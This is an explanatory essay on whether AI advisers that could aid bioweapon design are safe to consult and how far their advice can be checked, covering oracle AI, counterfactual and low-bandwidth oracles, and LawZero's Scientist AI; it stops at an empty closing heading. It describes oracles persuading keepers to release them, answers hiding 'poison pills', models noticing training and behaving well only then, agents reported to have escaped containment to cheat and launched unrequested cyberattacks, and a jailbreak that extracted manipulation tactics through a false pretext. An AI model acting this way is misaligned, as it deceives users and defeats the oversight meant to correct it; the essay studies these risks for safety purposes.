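# Whether it is safe to consult an AI that could explain how to build a bioweapon, and how far its advice can be checked

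## What it means to consult an AI adviser, and the two ways it can go wrong

An AI adviser is an AI system that people consult for answers, and that affects the world through what they do next. Scientists already ask chatbots such as Anthropic's Claude questions about biology, and the companies that build these systems hope that stronger ones will speed up drug discovery and help prevent pandemics. They also fear that a stronger system could help someone start a pandemic. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence*, a 2026 article on how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are preparing for biological misuse, reports Stanford microbiologist David Relman's view that scientists do not yet agree on how large the risk is.

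Suppose a medical research group asks a very capable AI system to design a treatment for a disease the group has studied for years. The system returns a long, detailed design, but nobody in the group can follow why it should work. Then a stranger asks the same system for a weapon that spreads disease.

The stranger brings the danger of misuse, in which a malicious person gets a correct answer and does harm with it. The research group faces the danger of unchecked advice, in which honest people act on a harmful answer because they cannot tell that it is harmful. Greater accuracy reduces the second danger but increases the first. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examines the transcripts of a 2025 trial in which beginners did laboratory work with the help of large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, and reports that the models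 frequently gave wrong advice. Such errors are a hazard to honest beginners, but they also hinder malicious ones, and they will hinder them less as the models improve.

### Who asks, who answers and who checks

The asker is the person who asks the question. The checker is whoever decides that an answer is correct and safe to act on, and may be the asker, a colleague, a drug regulator or another AI system. An oracle is a narrower kind of adviser. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, describes it as a confined AI with no physical manipulators, which people can reach only through text messages. A chatbot that also browses the web, runs code or places orders is an adviser whenever somebody asks it a question, but it is not an oracle, so arguments about the safety of oracles apply to it only in part.

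Uplift is how much more a person can achieve with AI help than without it. Authors use different baselines for this comparison. Chen Bo Calvin Zhang and colleagues, in a paper quoted in Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, ask whether beginners do better with a language model than with the internet alone. In Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), uplift means how much more harm an attacker caused with AI than without it.

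Uplift depends on how well a person would do without the adviser. Suppose one beginner in ten completes a task with a search engine and two in ten complete it with an adviser. The uplift is ten percentage points, which doubles the success rate. An expert who succeeds nine times in ten unaided would have little to gain from the same answers, however accurate or alarming they are. An adviser can also provide uplift without supplying new information. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), an interview with the biologist Steph Guerra, "bioweapons uplift" includes the lowering of motivational barriers as well as technical and operational ones. On that definition, an adviser that keeps a discouraged person going provides uplift even if every fact it supplies was already on the web.

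Some of what a person lacks may be impossible to convey in an answer. Tacit knowledge is practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words, such as sensing that an experiment is going wrong before any instrument shows it. Rodriguez and colleagues compare written laboratory instructions to a good recipe book, which does not make its owner a great chef. They also think missing skill was not the only thing that held the beginners back, because so much of the advice was wrong.

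### Why the same knowledge serves medicine and weapons

Knowledge is dual use when it can serve both protective and harmful ends. A treatment depends on knowing how a disease takes hold, how it spreads between people and how the body defends itself. That knowledge covers the body's weak points as well as its defences, so a reader could use it to protect people or to harm them. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team at Google DeepMind investigates suspicious activity on the company's models, says in the Irish Times article that the information behind a bioweapon is also the information behind an antidote or a vaccine. WHO's *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026) warns that many researchers may not fully recognise when their own work has dual-use potential.

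The physicist Michael Nielsen extends the idea beyond biology in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023). He argues that there is a sense in which human understanding is "always dual use", because a deep grasp of how the world works makes the world easier to change in any direction. Relativity and quantum mechanics, for example, were crucial to much of modern medicine and also helped lead to nuclear weapons. His claim is about deep understanding, so it does not imply that every answer is equally dangerous. A full explanation of how an approved vaccine protects a child would be more useful to an attacker than the vaccination schedule, which would be almost no help.

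Guerra hopes that AI systems will find patterns in biology that people have not been able to understand. Finding them would increase both dangers. If an AI discovers a previously unknown weakness, nobody will have prepared a defence against it. If it proposes a treatment that relies on an unfamiliar pattern, people will find the treatment hard to understand.

Dual use also makes it hard to identify malicious users by their questions. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* describes five cases from 2026 in which working scientists used Claude in ways that could have supported weapons development. Anthropic banned the accounts but said it could not assert that the scientists had intended harm. It said the cases were evidence of what its models could do, but did not show that anyone would ever turn this into a weapon. It is unclear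 from the public account whether the bans stopped something terrible or interrupted legitimate research.

The same difficulty arises outside biology. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, asked Claude Opus 5.5 for ways to make a coworker unhappy, and it declined. When they then said they suspected a coworker of planning to do this to them and wanted to be prepared, it listed the tactics, with examples, though anyone who wants the list could make the same claim.

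### How advice can mislead an honest asker

Even if developers prevented all misuse by refusing every malicious request and vetting every user, the research group would pass the vetting, receive its treatment design and be no better able to judge it. Refusing requests protects other people from malicious users, but it doesn't protect anyone who asks for advice and gets a wrong answer. The help the group needs depends on why the answer is wrong, and there are three main possibilities.

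The simplest failure is honest error, where a system gives a false answer but has nothing to gain by it. Researchers call this hallucination when the system states the falsehood confidently. For example, the adviser might give the wrong dose of a drug because its training data contained little about that drug. The group can catch this by consulting a second source that does not share the gap. The developer can make such errors rarer with better data and better calibration, which means matching the system's stated confidence to how often it is right.

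An adviser may also shape its answer to please the asker, which researchers call sycophancy. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) illustrates this with multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics. The researchers first find out which option the model picks without a hint from the user. In the sycophantic example, the user then says they prefer a different option, and the model agrees. A second source would not help the research group here if the group gave it the same hint and it had the same fault. An easier remedy is to leave one's own opinion out of the question, or to ask twice with opposite hints and see whether the answer changes.

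Deliberate deception is the third possibility. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) defines it, for language models, as a deliberate attempt to conceal or fabricate information to create or maintain a belief that the model itself considers false. (Whether a model has beliefs in the human sense is a separate matter; in practice researchers often go by what it answers when nobody is pushing it.) A strategic adviser chooses its answers for their effect on the asker, so it may mislead on purpose. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* imagines such a system handing over brilliant technology with undetectable "poison pills" inside. The group's treatment might work in every trial and still carry a flaw that the adviser put there. Hiding the group's opinion would not help, because the adviser is not trying to please anyone, and neither would more training data, because the adviser already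 has the right answer. *AI Deception* (2025) accordingly recommends work on calibration and data quality for hallucination, but adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to provoke the bad behaviour), causal analysis and governance for deception.

*Epistemic Traps* (2026) disputes these divisions, arguing that hallucination and sycophancy are mathematically the same failure. In its model, both occur when a system cannot tell its true objective from a simpler proxy that it can observe. In hallucination, the proxy is fluency in place of factual accuracy, and in sycophancy it is the user's agreement in place of honesty. A developer might reasonably look for a single fix on this basis. The user still needs to know which proxy is at work, because withholding an opinion removes the cue for agreement but does not stop the system from favoring fluency over accuracy.

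The line between hallucination and deception is also disputed. *AI Deception* counts a false answer as deceptive, regardless of intent, if it reliably gives the asker a belief at odds with the system's own, prompts the asker to act on that belief, and brings the system some actual or potential gain. Some hallucinations could meet this definition. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* would exclude them because it also requires a deliberate attempt to deceive.

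The more pressing problem for the research group is that the three faults can look identical in the adviser's answer. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) catalogues fabricated facts, omissions and misleading framings, and finds that each occurs both as an unplanned error and as a strategy. If the treatment design omits a serious side effect, the adviser may not have known about it, may have left it out because the group sounded eager, or may have withheld it for a purpose of its own.

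### Understanding, checking and trusting

The group can come to rely on the design by understanding it, checking it, or trusting its source. They understand an answer if they can give the reasons for it and say what would follow if part of it changed. They check an answer by establishing that it is correct and safe, using a test whose result does not depend on the adviser's word. They trust the source if they accept the answer because of what they know about whoever gave it.

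People can often check that something works without understanding why, or understand it and still find that it fails. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before John Vane explained in 1971 how it works, so they had checked it, at least loosely, without understanding it. Conversely, many drugs whose mechanism researchers understand, or think they understand, fail in patients. Arithmetic gives the clearest example of checking without understanding. Somebody who would struggle to find two whole numbers above one whose product is 8,051 can confirm in a minute that 83 and 97 work, without knowing how anyone found them. Nielsen suggests that many problems of technical design and mathematical proof are also, at least roughly, easy to verify and hard to solve.

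A treatment design is harder to check than a pair of factors, which can be confirmed with one multiplication. A drug has to help without doing harm, in bodies that differ from one another and over many years, and a clinical trial mostly finds the harms that its designers thought to measure in the time they allowed. A trial may be good enough to guard against honest error, but it is weaker against a strategic adviser, which may be able to work out what the trial will measure.

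Trust can also rest on evidence. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* proposes asking the system only questions that people could solve themselves with enough time, then exhaustively testing a random sample of perhaps a thousand answers. The testers have to choose the sample after the system has answered, because a system that could predict which questions they would test might answer those honestly and lie on the rest. If all thousand answers are correct, the testers can be 95 per cent confident that the overall error rate is below about 0.3 per cent, because a system with a higher rate would have had less than a one-in-twenty chance of getting them all right (0.997 to the power of 1,000 is about 0.05).

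That is a good result, but it describes the average answer. An adviser that corrupted one answer in ten thousand would pass the same test about nine times in ten. The treatment design may well also be outside the tested class, since the group asked the adviser for something it could not work out alone.

### The main views

People disagree about which of the two dangers is worse and how much checking or trust can achieve. One long-standing view is that a system that only answers questions is safer than one that acts, because a person decides whether to act on its output. Others hold that the answers themselves are the danger, especially if there is what Nielsen calls a "recipe for ruin" (simple, inexpensive instructions that would let one person cause a global catastrophe). A more reassuring view is that most people who obtained the instructions would lack the practical skill to carry them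 out. As for the honest asker, pessimists argue that nobody can check advice from an intelligence far superior to their own. Researchers who work on supervising such systems reply that, with the right methods, a weaker checker can catch a stronger adviser's mistakes. One could also hold that the group may sometimes trust advice whose reasoning it cannot follow, much as patients trust their doctors.

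## The case that an AI which only answers questions is safer

The main argument for an AI that only answers questions (an oracle) is that people can reject a bad answer before it does harm, whereas they notice a bad action only after it has happened. If an oracle designs a treatment, for example, somebody still has to make the drug, a review board has to approve the trial and a doctor has to give the first dose, and any of them can refuse.

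The case is even stronger if the oracle has no goals in the world and no open-ended task. Suppose a developer gives an AI agent a budget and an internet connection and tells it to cure a disease. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026), points out that staying in operation and gaining control over the world help achieve almost any goal. The agent would therefore have a reason to collect money and equipment and to resist being switched off, though nobody asked it to do either. An oracle finishes its task when it answers, so if nothing that happens afterwards affects how well it has done, it has no reason to collect money or keep running.

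Rival groups might also find it easier to agree on an oracle. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* observes that libertarians, communists and religious groups would each want to give an autonomous AI their own values, but would all accept that a safe oracle is one that stays in its box and answers accurately. That description is much shorter than any full account of human values, so the paper predicts that a safe oracle would be far easier to build. The difference in difficulty is probably smaller than the paper suggests, because even a truthful summary of a drug trial has to leave out most of the data, and deciding which side effects a patient would want to hear about takes some understanding of what patients value.

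### How far confinement helps

In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) analyse ways of controlling an oracle and conclude that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. A companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, calls oracles "strictly safer" than general AIs. This is hard to dispute, because an unrestricted AI could do everything an oracle can, including talk to people, and much more. But an AI can be safer than an unrestricted superintelligence and still be dangerous.

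The companion paper presents physical confinement as the least worrying part of the problem. Builders can give the machine no moving parts, put it in a cage that blocks radio signals and bury it in concrete. The paper recommends crude barriers like these because a clever machine might hack an electronic lock but could not break down a wall. Builders can also reset the oracle after each run, which makes some long-term plans harder, or put the same question to several oracles that cannot communicate, so that a lie works only if they all tell the same one. However, this last check needs oracles that differ in design and motivation, and systems that learned from much the same data may well fail in the same way.

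The oracle can still communicate through all of these barriers, and the paper's main concern is that it would persuade its keepers to release it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, tested this by playing a boxed AI in five games. The people guarding him stood to win ten dollars if they kept him in, and he persuaded three of the five to let him out. Five games at those stakes are weak evidence of how a trained guard would behave with far more to lose, but an oracle might also be more persuasive than a human. The paper also warns that even if the oracle persuaded no one, a society could come to depend on it so heavily that it would not dare turn it off.

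So being free to decline the oracle's advice protects people only if the oracle isn't choosing its words to talk them out of refusing. Whether it does this depends on what it gains from its answers.

### Rewarding the oracle only when nobody reads its answer

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) assumes an oracle that is arbitrarily intelligent, always acts to get the most reward, and would get the greatest possible reward by escaping. It also assumes that at least one possible answer would eventually lead people to release the oracle. An ordinary oracle would give that answer. Its owners could remove the incentive to do so by always switching it off before they read anything, but that would also remove its incentive to answer correctly.

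The *counterfactual oracle* gets round this by leaving the matter to chance. Its owners ask about a quantity F that they will later be able to measure, such as a company's profit next year, and the oracle answers with a number, o. Usually the owners then switch it off with a reward of zero, and read the answer only afterwards. Occasionally, at random, there is an "erasure" instead, and no human ever sees the answer. An automatic system stores it, waits until F becomes known and rewards the oracle according to how close it came. The rule is

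R = I × S(F, o)

where I is 1 if there is an erasure and 0 if there is not, and S is a score that is highest, on average, when the oracle gives its true expectation of F. A common choice for S is minus the squared error, −(F − o)².

The average reward is the probability of an erasure multiplied by the average score during erasures. Let m be the average value of F during erasures. The average squared error in those cases is the variance of F plus (m − o)². Nobody reads the answer during an erasure, so o cannot affect F, and neither the variance nor m depends on it. The oracle can therefore reduce only (m − o)², which it minimizes by answering o = m.

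An answer that manipulates its reader would get less reward than an accurate one. Manipulation can work only if someone reads the answer, and in that case the rule multiplies the reward by zero. If the answer is erased before anyone reads it, it scores badly for being inaccurate. The oracle does not know in advance whether its answer will be read, but this makes no difference because only erased answers can add to its reward.

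The rule also removes the incentive to make self-fulfilling predictions, which come true because people hear them. If a trusted oracle announces that a sound bank will fail, depositors may withdraw their money and make it fail. If it announces that the bank will survive, they leave their money in and the bank survives. An oracle rewarded for accurate public forecasts would score perfectly either way, so it could determine whether the bank failed without losing any reward.

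Armstrong and O'Rourke simulated a milder version, with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the prediction, each company's profit was a fixed number. If people did see it, the profit became 70 per cent of that number plus 60 per cent of the prediction. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 after a public prediction of 6 (4.2 plus 3.6). An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its public predictions would do best to predict 10.5, because 4.2 plus 60 per cent of 10.5 is 10.5. Publishing that prediction would make it correct and raise the company's profit by three-quarters. The counterfactual oracle learned to predict the original 6. Its error fell to zero when its predictions were erased before anyone saw them, but not when they were published, because it was predicting what profits would be if nobody saw its predictions.

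That mismatch is one drawback of the design, and the need to score answers is another. If the research group asks whether its treatment will work, the answer is informative only if the group would run the trial during an erasure. The group must not respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question, because the first would then be predicting a world that the second had influenced. The oracle also learns slowly because it gets feedback only from erasures. If one episode in a hundred ends in an erasure, it takes about 50,000 episodes to get feedback 500 times, although the owners can ask several questions in each.

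A more basic doubt is whether training with this reward produces a system that tries to maximise it. The derivation shows only what such a system would do. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) describe goal misgeneralisation, in which an AI learns a goal that produces the intended behaviour throughout training and testing but different behaviour in use. A reward of zero would not deter an oracle that had learned to value escape for its own sake.

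### Answering from a short list

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the *low-bandwidth oracle*, can only pick its answer from a list. Its owners draw up the list and satisfy themselves that none of the answers would lead to the oracle's release. Even an oracle that would prefer to escape cannot do so if no answer on the list would let it out.

A choice from a list of N answers conveys at most log₂ N bits of information. A yes or no conveys one bit, a choice among 32 answers five, and a choice among 1,024 answers ten. A 100-character message using only lower-case letters and spaces has 27¹⁰⁰ possible forms, or about 475 bits. An AI limited to five bits per answer would need 96 answers to spell it out. The weak point is choosing a safe length. Unless the owners write out every answer themselves, they have to estimate the shortest message that could do harm, and it is not obvious how to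 do that for an AI much cleverer than they are.

Ten bits can still be very valuable to a group with 1,024 candidate drugs and money for one trial, because they can identify which drug to test. But the right drug has to be on the list already, so the group cannot ask for a design that nobody has thought of, which is what it wanted from its adviser. It also gets no reasons for the answer.

Answers to some questions are also hard to score. If the group funds whichever project the oracle recommends, it will never find out how the others would have done. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding a second project at random and rewarding the oracle for the difference between the two. The problem of self-fulfilling predictions also returns, because people read these answers. If an oracle names the share most likely to rise, investors may buy it and push up the price. The design therefore works best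 for questions where publishing an answer doesn't change which answer is best.

An oracle's owners can easily undo the limit on message length by accident. Suppose they trust any five-bit message but need ten bits, so they ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. Each half comes from a list of 32 safe messages, but there are 1,024 ways to combine them, and nobody has checked the combinations. If the owners can score only the complete answer, both oracles gain from assembling a dangerous one. The owners can prevent this by verifying and rewarding each half before asking for the next, but only when the question divides into parts they can check separately. Each oracle's reward must also depend only on its next answer, or a single oracle could spread a harmful message over many replies that are harmless on their own.

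### Scientist AI

Both oracle designs are meant to make a machine harmless even though it may have the goal of escaping. In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues propose building one without such a goal. They call it Scientist AI, after an idealised scientist who tries to understand the world but not to change it.

It has two parts. A world model proposes theories that would explain the available data, and an inference machine uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. The inference machine does not pick the likeliest theory and reason from that alone. It averages over all of them, giving each theory a weight according to how well the data support it:

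P(answer) = sum over theories of P(theory given the data) × P(answer given the theory)

Suppose two theories fit what the research group knows about its disease. The first has a probability of 80 per cent and implies a 1 per cent chance that the treatment causes serious harm. The second has a probability of 20 per cent and implies a 40 per cent chance. The average, weighted by probability, is 8.8 per cent (0.8 plus 8), nearly nine times the figure the group would get by using only the more probable theory. No computer could list every theory, so a neural network has to approximate this average. Bengio and colleagues expect the approximation to improve with more computing power, because their training objective has a single best solution. They argue that the system would become safer as it became more accurate.

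Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, think present systems get hidden goals from two sources. Language models first learn to imitate text that people wrote while pursuing goals of their own. Developers then reward the models for answers that human raters approve of, and, as Bengio notes in his 2026 essay, raters can be flattered or deceived. They expect their proposed system to have no hidden goals, partly because it is designed to avoid both sources. It would treat the sentence "this drug is safe" as a claim that a particular company made on a particular date, not as a fact, and would have to explain why the company made it. It could then learn that people lie, flatter and seek power without learning to do so itself.

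The training would also be "consequence-invariant", meaning that the consequences of the system's predictions would never affect its training. The developers would fix the data in advance and reward the system only for explaining them, so it would get no reward for pleasing a user or moving a market. As a further precaution, the 2025 proposal suggests asking for predictions about an imagined world where the system does not exist or has no influence, much as a counterfactual oracle predicts a world where nobody reads its answer.

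Training could still produce a schemer by accident, but Bengio and colleagues argue that this is very unlikely because a scheme would require many coordinated errors. Suppose a plot works only if the system understates the danger on fifty questions, and an innocent error would do this one time in ten on each. If the errors are independent, the chance of all fifty is one in 10⁵⁰. But if one hidden goal could produce all fifty, the chance is that of the goal arising. The paper's theorem deals with this by assuming that dangerous predictors are rare to begin with and that training does not steer towards them. Under these assumptions, it shows that dangerous predictors are improbable. Bengio and colleagues give reasons to believe both assumptions, but a critic who thinks that learning to predict the world tends to create goals would reject the second.

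The Alignment Forum's *Oracle AI* relays an old argument on the critic's side that few of a system's possible beliefs are correct, so anything that finds the correct ones is already optimising towards a goal. Bengio and colleagues could accept this and still keep most of their case. Fitting theories to a fixed set of data is optimisation, but it doesn't favour one future over another. The danger would come from a system that could improve its score by changing the world, for instance by making it easier to predict. Their training rules are meant to ensure that no such change can improve the score.

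Even if all this holds, it gives an honest asker only a limited guarantee. Bengio and colleagues define honesty as calibrated, non-strategic prediction, so an honest system can still be wrong if its data are poor. In his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (ELK is "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows), Bengio argues that such a system may withhold knowledge but will not lie. If he is right, the research group could rely more on a confident answer than on a hesitant one, because the hesitant answer might conceal something the system had worked out.

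### What LawZero has published and built

Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, in June 2025 to develop Scientist AI. So far its public output has been mostly argument. It released the safety paper in July 2026, and its research page also lists a non-technical overview. The overview divides agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the ways a system can act on the world). LawZero plans to increase intelligence and limit the other two.

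The same page describes an experiment in which researchers disturbed the internal activity of language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters while the models processed a passage, then asked which sentence they had disturbed. The models could easily identify it, often with perfect accuracy. Some training methods involve similar disturbances, so the researchers suggest that a model might be able to notice when it is in training. A model with hidden goals could then behave well only during training, which would make good behaviour in training harder to trust. The experiment doesn't show that any model does this, but it slightly strengthens the case for training a system without hidden goals in the first place.

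Large parts of the design are still missing. Converting ordinary text into attributed claims is the step that is supposed to keep human goals out. The 2026 paper describes what this step must achieve but gives no finished algorithm for it. In July LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from NVIDIA to train and evaluate core components at scale. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. Until then, there is no trained Scientist AI to test the claim that accuracy and safety increase together.

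### Why people turn advisers into agents

The argument for oracles assumes that people will leave them as oracles, but companies can make money by turning them into agents. Suppose an adviser finds the fix for a software fault in one minute, and a person needs nine more to read the fix and apply it. A company that lets the adviser apply the fix itself gets the work done ten times as fast and can employ fewer people. Its competitors then have to do the same or fall behind. Companies may do this even if they don't believe agents are safe, as long as employing someone to check and apply the fixes costs more than the occasional mistake.

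Developers have mostly pursued autonomous agents. Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026) reports Bengio's view that the leading laboratories keep doing so because they expect immediate profit and lower costs. His September essay followed months of incidents in which agents coordinated unrequested cyberattacks and escaped their containment to cheat on tasks.

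LawZero has adapted to this demand. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours, writes that the biggest practical objection to Scientist AI used to be that "the world wants agents". According to Wiblin, Bengio now believes the same honest predictor can become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. In the 2026 design, ordinary code that people can inspect would propose actions, and the predictor would estimate the harm each might cause. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. The predictor forecasts the consequences, and the paper calls for independent verification and other controls in case the forecast is wrong.

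This may be a good way to make agents safer, and it is the first use that LawZero plans, but it gives up much of the original case for oracles, which relied on a human being able to decline any action. Here the predictor makes most of these decisions, too fast for a human to follow, and an honest mistake that a doctor might have caught could go straight into effect. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) acknowledges that the safety argument does not by itself cover larger agentic systems built on the predictor. Wiblin also reports that some critics doubt the approach would be so technically solid in practice, or think it will arrive too late to matter because frontier systems are advancing so fast.

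### When the asker is the danger

All of these designs aim to produce an adviser that tells the truth, which also helps a stranger who wants to build a weapon. The counterfactual oracle is rewarded for accuracy no matter who reads the answer later. The low-bandwidth oracle slows the stranger down, but not by much if he can keep asking, since twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out one possibility from more than a million. If he already has a plan and wants to know whether it would work, he may need only one answer. Leaving a human free to decline the advice is no safeguard if that human intends harm.

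Scientist AI has a partial defence. Before releasing an answer, the system would estimate how much answering raises the probability of a specified harm compared with staying silent, and would withhold the answer if the increase exceeded a set threshold. That could block a blatant request. It is less useful for a dual-use question, because a system that knows nothing about who is asking must either answer both the stranger and the research group or refuse both.

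The owner also sets the threshold, and a malicious owner could remove it. Bengio and colleagues therefore place misuse outside the scope of their safety argument, and Infobae reports Bengio's warning that even a safe method can do harm in the wrong hands. How much this matters depends on what a true answer could contain. If there are discoverable instructions for causing a catastrophe, an honest question-answering AI with no goals would be very useful for finding them.

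## The case that the answers themselves are the danger

To explore whether a recipe for ruin could exist, Nielsen imagines asking an all-knowing oracle for a simple recipe that would let a bright teenager with $10,000 and a month build a world-destroying device without arousing suspicion. He also asks what the cheapest such device would cost. The oracle might reply that nothing of the kind is possible. But if it produced a recipe, people would learn that they had survived so far partly because nobody knew enough to write one.

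These questions are about physics and existing technology. Nielsen asks them before any question about AI so that sceptics have to say whether the recipe exists before they say whether an AI could find it. Conversations about whether a superintelligent AI could end the world often stop when someone replies that no AI will ever be that powerful, but that reply doesn't apply to an oracle assumed to know everything. When Nielsen put such questions to people, their intuitions varied widely, and the differences seemed to influence how much they worried about AI.

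If a recipe might exist, any one of four conditions would prevent a disaster: no recipe actually exists, AI cannot find it, safeguards keep it from users, or nobody able to use it would want to. Nielsen doubts all four. If each had an even chance of holding, regardless of the others, the risk of all four failing would be one in sixteen.

### Whether a recipe for ruin exists

One objection is that destroying the world seems to take far more energy than a teenager could supply. Nielsen answers with an example from Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle*. Ice-9 is a form of water that is solid at room temperature and turns any ordinary water it touches into more Ice-9, so a single crystal dropped in the sea would freeze every ocean. Whoever dropped it would supply almost no energy, because each bit of frozen water would freeze the next. Fires and epidemics also spread from small beginnings.

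Another reason for doubt is that if Ice-9 were possible, water molecules would have fallen into that arrangement by chance long ago. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), Nielsen replies that there are too many possible arrangements for chance to have tried more than a minute fraction of them, even over billions of years. Someone who understood water well could go straight to the promising ones. The fact that Ice-9 has not formed so far is therefore good evidence that it will not form by accident next year, but it does little to show that nobody could design it.

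Past experience may not help much either. Nielsen imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and magnesium sand. Carbon dioxide smothers most flames, so the inhabitants would never have seen a fire and would think a planet-wide one absurd. But magnesium can burn in carbon dioxide, and an inhabitant who learned enough chemistry could set the landscape alight with a little oxygen and a spark. Nielsen has checked the chemistry only roughly. The example shows how a civilisation could have the means to destroy itself without suspecting it, but gives no evidence that ours does.

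In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey ones are harmful or mixed, and a black ball would by default destroy the civilisation that drew it. Nuclear weapons were grey because they need several kilograms of material that is very hard to produce. Nielsen estimates that the energy in a one-kiloton explosion would cost only about $50,000 as electricity, whereas the project that built the first atomic bombs cost more than $20 billion in 2023 dollars. Bostrom imagines a world where anyone could make a nuclear bomb from common materials, and thinks it plausible that hundreds of people would each destroy at least one city.

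According to his vulnerable world hypothesis, continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world first leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from breaking the law, countries cannot reliably work together to solve global problems, and people's motives are so varied that a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly themselves. By devastation he means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population (about 1.2 billion people today), or a drop in global economic output of more than half for over a decade.

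A technology can meet this definition without being easy enough for a teenager to use. Suppose five people with moderate skills needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb. Bostrom thinks most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could instead make something in a year that would kill billions in a single release, he thinks civilisation would probably fall within a few years. The more harm a technology can do in one attack, the harder it can be to use and still meet the definition.

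Bostrom considers it an open question whether his hypothesis is true, but he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. According to the rival view, which Nielsen calls the Friendly World Hypothesis, such capabilities are extremely unlikely to arrive, even if governments remain as limited as they are now. In *Which Future?* (2026), Nielsen prefers to ask how vulnerable the world is, because the answer changes with the world's technology and institutions. For example, a germ's ability to cause a pandemic depends partly on how well people's immune systems can fight it. A recipe that would be disastrous today might therefore be harmless if people were better protected.

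### What an AI could discover by thinking

A superintelligent AI could know far more than people do and still be far from all-knowing. Nielsen describes three barriers to what it could discover. The intellectual barrier is that some problems may be too hard even for a superintelligence to think through. The resource barrier is that some discoveries need expensive equipment, however clever the discoverer. Physicists, for example, had to build an enormous particle accelerator to find the Higgs boson. The experimental barrier is that nobody can learn certain facts without observing the world.

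Nielsen explains the experimental barrier by imagining an AI with a perfect theory of physics and unlimited computing power. It might work out that a molecule like DNA could exist, but not that human beings are actually built with it, because that depends on how life began and evolved on Earth, and the same laws of physics would have allowed other histories. Somebody has to look to find out which possibility is real. For the same reason, the research group's adviser could not deduce from physics alone how the disease the group studies behaves in patients.

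This barrier protects us less than it might seem to, because scientists have already published a huge number of observations. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, learned from public data and has predicted more than 200 million structures, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* (2026). A clever reasoner can also infer a lot from a single observation. Nielsen once suggested that a superintelligence in 1800 could not have worked out nuclear weapons by thought alone. The writer Gwern Branwen replied that the sun would have been a strong clue, since nobody could explain what powered it. That clue would have pointed to an unknown source of energy, but would not have shown anyone how to build a bomb.

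Reasoning alone is most productive where people already have an accurate theory. Researchers invented public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a key, from ideas already in mathematics and computing. But even a complete theory may not be enough. Physicists know the basic equation that governs water molecules, but as far as Nielsen knows, they have not derived the equations for how water flows from it. His intuition is that superintelligent AI will make many discoveries of this kind and be capable of finding recipes for ruin.

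An adviser that only answers questions can also get past the experimental barrier if people run experiments and tell it the results. An attacker doing this alone would need a laboratory, and perhaps practical skill that no answer can convey, so the recipe would no longer be cheap or simple. But honest scientists might run the same experiments for good reasons and publish the results, and then the attacker wouldn't have to run them.

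### Why an obedient AI leaves the danger in place

Many researchers hope to make powerful AI safe by aligning it, which usually means getting it to do what its users or developers intend. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that this danger would remain even if alignment fully succeeded. An AI that obeyed every user would help a malicious one build a weapon. Nielsen thinks the crucial issue is how much destructive power the AI makes available, whether to a person or a rogue machine.

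Developers can train an AI to refuse such requests, but somebody has to decide which truths are too dangerous to tell. Nielsen expects armies, open-source groups and people who value truth above caution to decide differently. Since one leak could be enough, every sufficiently capable system would have to refuse, including those whose owners do not want refusals. He also argues that unrestricted systems are easier to build, because understanding the world is a single, well-defined goal, whereas people disagree about what an AI should withhold, and their opinions change.

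In *Which Future?*, Nielsen compares aligning a powerful AI to trying to make matches safe. Societies control fire with fire-resistant materials, building codes and alarms, rather than with matches that can't burn down a house. As of 2014, the United States spent more than $300 billion a year on fire safety. Nielsen wants similar efforts to protect the world outside the AI. He also suspects that training chatbots to behave well has increased the danger, because well-behaved chatbots attract customers and investors, whose money speeds up the development of more powerful systems.

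Unlike matches, which are cheap to make, the most capable AI systems still take enormous resources to build, so refusals in a few systems could keep a dangerous answer out of reach for some time. Nielsen expects the cost to fall until small groups can build equally capable systems. If he is right, refusals mainly delay access to dangerous answers, and their value depends on how defenders use that time.

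### Ability and motive

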